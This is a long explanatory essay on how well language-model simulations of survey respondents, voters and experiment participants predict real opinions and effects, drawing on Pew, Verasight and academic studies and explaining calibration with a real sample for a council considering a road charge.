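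A model that predicts A/B tests can easily seem better than it is. If the new version won in 70% of a collection of tests, a program that always picks the new version will be right 70% of the time without reading either one. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) documents a project that had this problem. In its log of preregistered experiments, the first predictor's accuracy on 67 cases came from such base rates. Two production versions did no better than chance once the researchers adjusted for base rates. Neither rewording the prompt nor adding personas made a difference. As a remedy, the paper proposes having the model abstain when it is unsure.

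Li and Ji tried something similar with longer texts. They rewrote three of the climate interventions, either paraphrasing them, removing their persuasive force or reversing it, and measured how the predictions changed. Simulated beliefs mostly moved in a sensible direction. For example, reversing a message about the scientific consensus cut its predicted effect on belief by about 4.5 points. Simulated behaviour did not follow the text in the same way. Removing the persuasive force from that message raised its predicted effect on pro-environmental action by about 3.5 points.

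Part of the problem is that the models simulate people whose actions follow their beliefs too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among simulated ones. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes improved its predictions for one of the three interventions, barely changed them for another and made them much worse for the third.

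### Groups and field experiments

The direction of an effect is also easier to predict than its size in experiments on group decisions. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o repeat three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone, discussed the choice as equals or advised a leader. In one, participants chose a response to an epidemic after reading about either lives saved or lives lost. The simulated individuals matched the human results in all three experiments on whether there was an effect and in which direction. The simulated groups moved in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. Effect sizes were predicted less reliably, and the researchers recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on human groups.

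Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they take a job or enrol in health insurance. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) collected 276 of them from leading economics journals. For each of 1,261 conclusions, a GPT model was given a description of the experiment and chose between the real conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly 78% of the time.

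Random guessing would score 33%, but a fairer baseline is probably about 50%. Journals publish more effects than non-effects, so the "no effect" option was usually easy to dismiss, which left a coin toss between the other two. The model was almost always right on 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong on 18%, so asking it again would rarely have revealed a mistake. It was least accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Chen and colleagues removed exact figures from the conclusions, so their test does not cover effect sizes.

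Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested whether models can predict the size of an effect. They used two trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Official records showed who had been vaccinated. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held back for testing. The team fine-tuned four open-weight models on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, then used them to estimate the payment's effect. The estimates were 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

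Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4o estimated the effect at 4.2 points, the same figure the original researchers had published. But GPT-4o was trained after that publication, so it may have reproduced the number from its training data.

Batistoni and colleagues also gave the open-weight models data from a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's own participants. This brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced the pilot's. In the Swedish pilot, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and models trained on that pilot alone predicted an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across the five Swedish interventions, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for a prediction that no intervention would have any effect.

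This trial could not have shown much predictive skill even if the models had it, because most of the real effects were close to zero and random variation in the test sample could by itself produce an error of up to 3.5 points. Many policy trials have the same problem. When the real effects are this small, a simulator has to be extremely accurate to be useful.

### Asking for the effect directly

Many of these tests used GPT-4o or smaller models, which are now well behind the best. The most informative test of current models is in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the registered plan for a study and asked them to forecast its treatment effects directly, without simulating people, and to give a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The models could not search the web, and Vivalt used only papers whose results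 came out after each model's stated knowledge cutoff.

The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its average error was 0.098 standard deviations, about 20% lower than the 0.122 that would have come from ignoring the plan and always predicting the average effect of the other papers. The difference in median error was larger, 0.053 against 0.082.

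The forecasts were also about the right size. The line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86, fairly close to the slope of 1 expected from correctly sized forecasts. For five of the six models that Vivalt tested, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside the 80% range, and effects with wider ranges tended to be harder to predict. Hewitt had told Miller that simulations needed this kind of uncertainty estimate because people may otherwise trust a model too much in some cases and too little in others.

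It is unclear whether the better result came from the newer models or the direct question, since Vivalt did not also have the same models simulate participants. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. Still, the direct method is cheap enough for the council to try. The council could describe the leaflet trial it would run if it had the money, then ask a model to predict the effect and give a range, without using personas.

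## Two tests from 2026: Pew's surveys and the US Senate races

Estimating how many residents support the road charge is simpler than estimating treatment effects, and it may be all a council wants to know. Two American organisations tested simulated populations on this simpler kind of task in the autumn of 2026. The Pew Research Center, a non-profit that runs opinion surveys, had digital twins answer survey questions and compared the results with real polls. Verasight, a survey firm, used simulated voters to forecast 14 Senate races. Both found that the simulations did worse than real surveys.

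Both also had reasons to welcome that result. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Pew has built its reputation on them. Two days before Pew's test came out, Deane (2026) promised readers in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but a weak simulator is easy to build, so it matters how each organisation built its own.

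### Pew's digital twins

For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), Pew researchers gave AI models profiles of individual people and had the models answer survey questions in their place. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. The results also varied by model.

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of the field, describes a test from the same year that appears to be Pew's. The researchers reproduced three recent questionnaires from the American Trends Panel, the group of adults who regularly answer Pew's surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated share of people giving each answer was off by roughly 12 percentage points on average. A poll of eleven people chosen at random would have about the same average error when opinion is evenly split.

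The simulated public was also too uniform. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the Pew study, found that nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer to some questions, and that the simulation tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. If 65% of residents want more buses but 97% of simulated respondents do, a council could think it has a consensus and fail to prepare for the third of the city that disagrees.

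Pew also examined how simulated respondents express certainty and factual knowledge. Ignorance is hard for models to simulate, because a model playing someone who has never heard of road charging can still draw on a great deal of text about it. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) describes a 2025 Verasight test in which about 3% of real people answered "don't know" to a question about President Trump, while the best model almost never did. Missing that 3% hardly matters. But if a survey asked about a local scheme announced last week, "don't know" might be the most common answer, and a simulation that left it out would attribute opinions to many people who have none.

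### Familiar questions and leaked answers

Pew tested "timely and topical" questions separately, which is worth doing because Verasight's earlier work found larger errors on newer questions. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that the THESEUS system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in the congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes the same pattern in Verasight's 2025 research, with an error of about 4 points on a frequently polled question and 9.8 to 18.2 points on new questions about immigration.

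One explanation is leakage, which happens when a model's training data includes the answers to a test. Pollsters have measured Trump's approval thousands of times and newspapers have printed the results, so a model may have memorized roughly the right figure.

Leakage is probably not the whole explanation. Approval of a president, like voting, depends so heavily on party that a model told each person's party could do well without having seen any polls. Opinions on a new immigration rule are harder to infer. It makes little difference to the council which explanation is right, because a road charge is unfamiliar and opinions on it depend only weakly on party.

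For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff), Verasight also tried to avoid choosing the questions itself by inviting other pollsters and market researchers to submit them. It put the questions to 2,000 American adults and a matching set of simulated adults. The simulated answers did not reproduce the human response patterns on either political or non-political questions.

### Forecasting 14 Senate races

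Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used 14 competitive races in the November 2026 midterms because their results could not yet be in a model's training data. Morris, Leff and Enns wrote the paper and finished its forecast five weeks before election day.

They started with post-stratification, which pollsters use when the people who answer a poll differ from the population. Suppose graduates make up 40% of a city but 70% of the people who answer a poll, and 60% of graduates and 30% of other residents support the road charge. The raw poll would show 51% support. Weighting each group by its real share of the city gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30, or 42%. This is the same weighted average that turns simulated answers into one percentage, applied to groups instead of individual respondents.

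Statisticians call each group a cell, and the full list of cells with their sizes a frame. Verasight's frame had 21 million cells, each a different combination of traits. The census doesn't ask Americans how they vote, so the team calibrated the frame, adjusting it to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on how many people identify with each party, which came from a survey of real people.

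The team drew 1,000 personas for each state from the frame. It then used GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, to estimate the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. A persona might count as 0.7 of a Democratic vote and 0.3 of a Republican one. The team added these up to forecast the two-party margin in each state, which is the gap between the Democrat and the Republican when only their votes are counted, so a result of 52% to 48% is a margin of four points.

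To score the forecasts, the team used the root-mean-square error, or RMSE. If $\hat{m}_j$ is the predicted margin in race $j$, $m_j$ is the real one and there are $n$ races, then

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat{m}_j - m_j\right)^2}$$

Squaring makes large misses count for more. A forecaster who misses three races by 2, 2 and 11 points has an average error of 5 but an RMSE of 6.6.

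The team compared the simulation with averages of real polls from the same day, so neither included information from the last five weeks of the campaign.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in favour of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| RMSE after removing that average error | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

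The third row follows from the first two, because the squared RMSE equals the squared average error plus the variance of the errors. This row shows that the simulation did worse than the polls mostly because it leaned too far towards the Republicans everywhere. The simulation was only slightly worse than the polls at predicting the differences between states.

The calibration may partly explain that lean. Republicans won the presidency in 2024, but Democrats gained nine Senate seats in 2026, so a simulator that starts from the 2024 electorate and has too few voters change their minds will overestimate the Republican vote. The simulation's errors fit this explanation, as they were largest among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are hard to infer from party or past vote. But the polls leaned the same way, so the simulation may also have missed whatever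 the pollsters missed, such as a late swing.

Fourteen races in a single election are a small sample, so a difference of one winner means almost nothing, and one extra miss of 20 points would account for the whole gap in RMSE. Verasight also used preliminary returns, which The New York Times had reported by November 5, two days after the election. Some states take much longer to count postal votes. Later ballots will change some margins, though probably not enough to reverse the result.

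Verasight's commercial interest is less of a concern here because the company had no influence over the votes and used a recent model and a detailed frame. Another team might still have built a better simulator.

Pollsters can also survey voters again in the final week, an advantage that a comparison frozen in late September leaves out. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares five organisations' final polls in the six closest Senate races. The most accurate, by The New York Times and Siena, missed the margin by 2.1 points on average. The least accurate, by Emerson, missed by an average of 7.15 points in the four races it polled. These are plain averages over fewer races, so they aren't directly comparable with Verasight's RMSE, but they show that late polls can be very accurate or badly wrong. A simulation frozen in September would need new information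 about the campaign to improve in the same way.

The Senate forecast still seems to have been far more accurate than Pew's twins. A vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so an error of 8.3 points in the margin is only about 4 points in each candidate's share, compared with 12 points on the questionnaires. Verasight calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for simulation, and the comparison supports that. Questions about a council's road charge are probably more like Pew's.

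### Eighteen models and the order of a prompt

A 2024 feeling-thermometer study by Bisbee and colleagues had already shown these problems. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* notes that 48% of the study's simulated coefficients differed significantly from the real survey's, and 32% of those had the wrong sign. In roughly 15% of all cases, a researcher relying on the simulation would have concluded that a trait went with warmer feelings when it went with colder ones, or the reverse. The same prompt also gave different results over three months. Researchers have still often cited the study as evidence that simulation works, because ChatGPT got the overall averages right.

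In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) ran a broader test. They asked 18 models, from small ones that run on a local computer to large commercial ones, to predict people's positions on a range of policies, and compared the predictions with a large academic survey of American voters. The models did better than random guessing, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones. But the errors were still too large for marketers or public officials to use the predictions in practice, and newer models hadn't improved enough on older ones for the researchers to expect the problem to disappear.

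On every issue, the models relied heavily on the person's party. For a Republican, they seemed to predict a typical Republican's answer and made much less use of the rest of the profile. This works tolerably well for white Republicans but much less well for Black Republicans, and accuracy fell substantially for such uncommon combinations of traits. Yet companies and journalists often say simulation is most useful for hard-to-reach groups.

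The most worrying result for anyone who wants to act on a simulated poll is that changing the order of the information in the prompt could move the overall estimate of public opinion by more than ten points. Shor and colleagues kept the wording and the information about each person the same and changed only the order. Without giving it any thought, the council's analyst might describe the electrician as someone who "drives to work and votes Conservative" or who "votes Conservative and drives to work", and get majority support from one version and majority opposition from the other. An analyst who wanted a particular answer could try several orders and report the most convenient result.

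More elaborate prompts do not reliably reduce error. In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight tried to improve its simulation with GPT-5, step-by-step reasoning and extra information about turnout and attitudes. Accuracy did not reliably improve and sometimes fell, and the simulation missed by 11.3 points on immigration. Verasight's first report found that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, did better than o3 and GPT-5, both of which OpenAI released later.

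Instability over time may be easier to solve. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study in which Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with real people and with respondents simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated surveys could become surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing the human ones. An analyst who reruns a simulation and gets the same figure therefore learns very little about whether it is right.

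### What simulated respondents get right

The results are better for some other tasks. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* cites a 2026 study in which models predicted answer shares on several Pew surveys more accurately than three simple baselines, including the historical average. Models therefore seem to add some information about the public as a whole, although in that study their predictions for supporters of different parties still contained errors.

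Market research has produced one of the strongest favourable results. Maier and colleagues (2025) had models reply in ordinary words, then converted each reply into a rating by comparing its meaning with a set of reference sentences. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* reports that, with GPT-4o, this method reached 90.2% of the correlation the researchers treated as attainable. The method did not consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity, and Maier and colleagues advise caution about subgroups. As with treatment effects, a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted level is right, which matters if a council needs to know whether support is above 50%.

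Simulated voters also mostly matched real ones on which group leaned further towards which party, though the simulated gaps between groups were too small. When Verasight compared the simulation with the CNN Voter Poll, the simulated and real gaps had a correlation of 0.79.

### Exaggerated or compressed?

Pew found the opposite, that simulated respondents exaggerate group differences. Both results can be right, and there are at least three possible reasons.

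Pew's questions seem to have covered many subjects, while Verasight's headline test covered only how people vote. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, with questions on health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. For example, they largely erased group differences in reported access to services, but exaggerated other differences by education, sex and race.

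Voting also leaves less room to exaggerate differences between groups. If 90% of one group and 10% of another vote Democratic, the real gap is 80 points. A simulator can overstate it by at most 20 points but can understate it by 80. On a question where two groups differ by only 5 points, almost any stereotype will exaggerate the gap.

Another likely reason is the way each team turned the model's output into answers, which can shrink or exaggerate a difference between groups. Suppose 65% of drivers and 45% of other residents oppose the road charge, and the model gives each driver a 58% chance of opposing it and everyone else a 48% chance. An analyst who averages these probabilities, as Verasight did with its voters, gets a gap of 10 points instead of the true 20. An analyst who records each persona's most likely answer finds that every driver opposes the charge and nobody else does, a gap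 of 100 points. If Pew's twins each chose a single answer, as people in a survey do, this would also explain why nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions.

Even the probabilities depend on how the analyst obtains them. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that a group's most common answer to the same question can differ between a model's stated probabilities and its next-word probabilities.

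Researchers also use "exaggerated" to mean different things. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) measures how much of the variation in people's answers a trait explains. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the models. For confidence in banks the figures are about 1.5% and as much as 67%. The study calls the simulated population a caricature. But a trait can explain more of the variation while the gap between groups shrinks. For two groups of equal size, where $g$ is the gap between their averages and $s$ is the standard deviation within each group, the share explained is

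$$\frac{(g/2)^2}{(g/2)^2 + s^2}$$

If two groups' averages are 20 points apart and the standard deviation within each group is 30, group membership explains 10% of the variation in answers. If a simulation halves the gap to 10 points but reduces the standard deviation to 4, group membership explains 61%. It predicts a person's answer much better despite the smaller gap, because everyone in a group answers almost alike. This reconciles many of the studies that seem to disagree, though perhaps not Pew's and Verasight's, since pollsters normally compare percentages.

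The models differed too, and Ratto found that models sometimes distort the same group in different ways on the same question. Verasight's 2025 test with GPT-4o mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Trump by 15 points, as Futurism reported, while its 2026 test with GPT-6-sol narrowed most gaps. But Verasight also changed the question and the method between the tests, so it's unclear which change mattered.

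The topic and the method of reading answers are probably the main causes. An easy, direct test would be to put Pew's questions to GPT-6-sol and score the output once by averaging probabilities and once by taking the most likely answer. Until someone does this, analysts can't correct the simulated gaps by simply widening or narrowing them, because they don't know in advance which correction a new question needs.

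### A policy aimed at a minority

Suppose the council is considering a discount on the road charge for a mostly immigrant district that has few buses and 8% of the city's population. The council wants to know whether residents need the discount, would use it, and would support the charge if they got it.

A simulator that compresses differences will make these residents look much like everyone else. The council may then conclude that they can reach work and hospital as easily as other people, and drop the discount. This danger is realistic because Ratto found that the models erased differences in access to services. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) gives an extreme example of compression. When the researchers replaced a persona's entire demographic identity, the model's answers moved by less than 2% of their error. If the answers were typically off by 10 points, replacing the identity moved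 them by less than 0.2 points. Race had the weakest and least stable influence, and the researchers advise against using simulated group opinions for purposes close to policy.

A simulator that exaggerates differences may instead show 95% of the district opposing the charge when the real figure is 60%. The council might then treat the residents as a bloc and overlook the 40% who already agree with it. It might spend money on a campaign to win residents over, or decide that consulting them is pointless.

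A simulator can also get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. *Necessary for What?* (2026) compared the answers of 11 models with those of real Americans on whether American ancestry is important for being "truly American". In six of the models, simulated respondents of Mexican origin were less likely to think so than those of English origin, whereas among real respondents they were more likely. A government that relied on such a simulation could design a citizenship campaign on a wrong assumption about which group is more likely to hold this belief.

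In Ratto's tests, the models' answers for particular groups were on the whole less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. The council could therefore have done better by ignoring the personas and assuming that the district thinks what the city thinks, though that is a poor basis for a policy meant to address a difference between the two. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Such policies are often intended for these groups.

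Real polls are also imprecise for small groups. A poll of 1,000 residents would reach about 80 people in the district, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. Small samples also affect tests of simulators. In Verasight's first test, the errors were about 8 points for the main demographic groups and 30 points for one very small group. But a group that makes up 1% of 1,500 respondents contains only 15 people, so random variation in the human answers could account for much of the 30-point error. It's less likely to account for the 15-point error among Black respondents, a much larger group.

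A pollster can interview more people in the district to shrink the margin of error, but adding simulated residents would not correct the model's mistake. The council might not even notice the mistake. If the simulation overstates support in the district by 15 points and is right everywhere else, the citywide figure will be off by only 1.2 points. Comparing the simulation with an ordinary citywide poll would almost certainly not reveal an error that small, so the council would have to interview people in the district.

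## Correcting simulated answers with a sample of real people

A council that has to interview residents anyway can use their answers to correct the simulation. In this method, called statistical calibration, the council asks a few hundred people about the road charge, has the model answer for the same people, and measures the model's error. It then removes that error from the simulated result for the whole city. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers need calibration whenever they want to draw firm conclusions about people from simulated answers, because improving the simulator cannot provide the same guarantee.

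### Why better prompts are not enough

Most attempts to improve simulated populations change how the model generates answers, by adding detail to the personas, rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model on old surveys. Researchers then check the answers against human data and, if the match is good, use the simulator for related questions where they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues accept this for exploratory work, such as choosing which leaflets to test, but they object that a good match on old questions puts no limit on the error for a new one.

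Ludwig and colleagues give two conditions under which an analyst could safely replace people with a model. First, the model must not have seen any of the relevant questions in training, including those the analyst wants to generalise to. Second, replacing real answers with simulated ones must not change the averages used to calculate the result. Checking the first condition usually requires an out-of-sample test, because companies rarely publish the training data of their best models. Checking the second requires the human answers, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

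Even small errors distort results if they are related to what the analyst is studying, such as the gap between drivers and other residents. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression on those labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

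Adding simulated respondents makes such intervals less reliable. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* gives an example in which 45% of people hold an opinion but each simulated respondent has a 50% chance of expressing it. A 95% interval contains the true figure 81% of the time when calculated from 100 simulated answers, but only 11% of the time when calculated from 1,000. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) therefore proposes using human data to choose how many simulated answers to count before the interval becomes too narrow.

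### The corrected estimate

Suppose the council's simulator puts citywide support for the charge at 62%. The council also polls 500 randomly chosen residents, and 51% of them support it. The analyst then writes a persona for each of the 500, in the same way as for everyone else, and 60% of these simulated counterparts support the charge. The simulator is nine points too high for people whose real answers the council knows, so the analyst takes nine points off the citywide figure:

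$$62 + (51 - 60) = 53$$

In general, if $f$ is a simulated answer and $y$ a real one, with $N$ simulated residents and $n$ real people, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - f_i\right)$$

Statisticians know this as prediction-powered inference, and survey researchers have used close relatives of it for decades.

The corrected estimate is 53%, although 51% of the real people polled said yes. The model predicted 60% support among the 500 people polled and 62% in the city as a whole, so the poll probably happened to reach slightly too many people of the kind who oppose the charge, such as suburban drivers. Adding the two-point difference corrects for this, much as pollsters do when they weight a sample by age or education.

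The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it predicted that every resident supported the charge, the estimate would be 100 + (51 − 100), or 51%, which is the poll result. But the method rests on other assumptions that a council could easily violate.

The 500 people and the personas must represent the same population, after weighting if necessary. If angry drivers are more likely than others to answer the poll, 51% is too low and the correction carries that error into the final figure. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, stress that the method cannot by itself fix a poll that misses certain people.

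The analyst must also simulate both groups in the same way. Shor and colleagues found that reordering a prompt could move an estimate by more than ten points. If the prompts for the 500 use one order and those for the rest of the city use another, the correction could be off by that much. The same problem arises if the personas for the 500 include how they voted but the citywide file lacks that information.

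The model must not have learned from the 500 answers used to correct it. Otherwise it will look more accurate on those people than it is on everybody else, and the correction will be too small. An analyst who wants to fine-tune the model on local answers has to set some of them aside for the correction.

Finally, the sample must be large enough to measure the error. The estimate is guaranteed to be right only on average over many possible samples, so the estimate from any one sample can still be wrong. With a few dozen real answers, both the correction and its margin of error can be unreliable.

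The correction also applies only to the number it was calculated for. If the simulator overstated support in the immigrant district by 15 points, subtracting nine points from every group would leave support there six points too high. The sample of 500 would include only about 40 people from that district, too few to measure the simulator's error there well. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a correction calculated for the whole population reduced the error in six of seven groups but raised it among women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

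### How much the simulation adds

Removing the bias does not make the estimate more precise. The difference between a real and a simulated answer varies from person to person, and if the simulator is poor at telling supporters from opponents, that difference varies more than the real answers do. The correction then adds noise. To prevent this, the analyst can use only a fraction $\lambda$ of the simulator's information:

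$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{city}} - \bar{f}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the estimate above, 51 + (62 − 60). With $\lambda = 0$ it is the ordinary poll. If the number of simulated residents is unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across people. The variance is smallest at $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $\sigma_y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. An ordinary poll would need

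$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people to be equally precise. This is the effective sample size. For the council's 500 residents, with every simulated answer a plain yes or no, the results are:

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Worth of 500 real answers with full correction | Best weight | Worth with best weight | Estimated support with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
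| 0.2 | 319 | 0.20 | 521 | 51.4% |
| 0.5 | 510 | 0.51 | 667 | 52.0% |
| 0.7 | 850 | 0.71 | 980 | 52.4% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the full correction leaves the council that reports 53% with the precision of a 319-person poll, so it would have done better to ignore the simulator. With the best weight, the council gains the equivalent of 21 more people, and its margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 4.3.

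The Columbia researchers found a correlation of 0.2 for digital twins built from hundreds of survey answers. Their demographic personas reached 0.145, which would make 500 real answers worth 511. If a council already has to poll 500 people, collecting the extra information to build a twin of each would gain it the equivalent of ten interviews over using the personas.

A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double the effective sample size, but simulators probably can't reach it for most opinions. If residents are evenly split on the charge and 80% would give the same answer two weeks later, the correlation between their two answers is 0.6. To reach 0.7, a simulator would have to predict residents' answers better than their own earlier answers do.

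Running the model more often on the same personas does not help either. Simulating more people does, but the returns soon diminish. In one example from *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, the correlation between simulated and real answers is 0.6, and 100 real answers combined with simulated answers for 900 other people are worth about 148 real answers. Simulating an unlimited number of people would raise this only to 156.

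### Savings in practice

Applied studies have mostly found gains near the bottom of this range. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applied the method to simulated participants and showed how to calculate the effective sample size. Adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective human sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. The Hullman paper, which Broska co-wrote, reports this figure and calls such gains modest.

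Krsteski and colleagues used only 100 real answers per question. They tested small models on two questions from Pew's panel, about living standards and the Supreme Court, and on how many calories Americans eat per day. Without correction, the four simulation methods were off by an average of 35% to 86% of the true value. Correction with the best weight on the simulated answers reduced the average error to about 3% to 5% and raised the effective sample size by 1% to 14%, depending on the question and method. Full correction lowered the effective sample size by an average of 32% to 43%. The best weights averaged 0.15 for the calorie question and 0.3 and 0.05 for the other two, so the corrected estimates made little use of the simulated answers.

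The same study compared fine-tuning with correction by dividing 1,000 real answers in different proportions between training the model and correcting its results. The error was lowest when only 200 answers were used for training. Using more for training made the estimates more precise but also more biased. A council with a small budget for interviews should therefore use most of the answers it collects for correction.

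Wei and Zhu ran the broadest test, on 83 questions from the General Social Survey and a national health survey. They used census records on more than three million people as the large file. The best language models increased the effective sample size by just under 3% on average, which would save the council about 15 interviews out of 500. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey answers increased it by 7 to 12%. The best predictor added about 35% on self-rated health and a few other health questions, but many political and social attitudes were hard to predict from demographics.

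Language models still have an advantage on new questions because they need no earlier answers to learn from. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini predicted about as well as a conventional model trained on data from 1,000 people. This advantage would help in predicting views on a road charge that no pollster has asked about, although opinions are probably harder to predict than health.

### Counting the simulator as extra respondents

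These studies used models that are now behind the best. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, with a different method. They asked each model directly for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, then calculated how many randomly chosen people a survey would need to have the same average error. On 961 older survey questions, the 16 models were as accurate as surveys of between 6 and 23 people. On 250 poll questions newer than the models, they were as accurate as surveys of between 7 and 49.

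An analyst can then average the poll with the model's prediction, counting the model as that many extra respondents. When Bang and colleagues did this with all 16 models, 100 real answers gave an estimate as accurate as 123 would have given alone. The gain is a fixed number of respondents rather than a percentage, so it matters most in small polls. A model that counts as 23 respondents makes a poll of 50 as accurate as a poll of 73, whereas the correction at a correlation of 0.2 makes it only as accurate as a poll of 52.

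But averaging gives up the guarantee, because it pulls the result towards the model's prediction without removing the model's error on that question. If there are 50 real answers and the model's prediction counts as another 23, a prediction that is 20 points too high raises the estimate by about six points. Such large errors do happen, and a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Asking a second model is a poor safeguard, because when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the next best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for populations that are underrepresented online and for single high-stakes questions. A vote on a road charge is arguably a high-stakes question of this kind.

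Real answers to related questions helped much more than extra models. On weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a survey of 31 people, or less than 33 when combined with those of twelve other models. When the prompt included real results for half of the other questions in the same poll, its estimates were as accurate as a survey of about 50 people. Estimates for groups such as young people or independents improved even more. On its own, the model was as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the group, and this rose to 163 when it was given the real result for the whole population.

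This is the most encouraging result for a council that wants to know what one district thinks, because a good citywide poll might considerably improve the simulated figure for the district. However, the test covered broad groups in one American poll, and a small immigrant district is closer to the populations for which Bang and colleagues recommend interviewing real people. A council would also do better to ask people every question in its survey than to drop some and let the model fill them in. With 50 real answers per question, asking 50 people every question was equivalent to having 81 respondents per question, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the rest.

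Splitting interviews equally among questions may waste some interviews if some questions' simulated answers are harder to correct than others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past pairs of human and simulated answers to predict which questions will be hardest to correct and assigns more real people to those. A wrong prediction makes the corrected results somewhat less precise but does not bias them in a large sample.

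### Policies nobody has lived under

All of this requires real answers to the council's question, which can be collected when the question asks for opinions about a proposal. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used choices that 267 volunteers had made between 67 proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They fine-tuned models on some of the volunteers and simulated the others. Combining the sample with the simulated answers gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. The group was not representative of Brazil, and the models predicted liberals and graduates more accurately than others, but the study shows that people can give usable answers about policies that don't exist yet.

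The council's 53% is likewise an estimate of what residents would say about the charge today. The council has no real answers to compare with the simulated ones on how many residents will switch to the bus, or how many will still support the charge after paying it for a year. The nine-point correction doesn't apply to these questions, because it measures the simulator's error on a different one. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers recommend using simulation when human data are impossible to collect, which is also when nobody can calibrate it.

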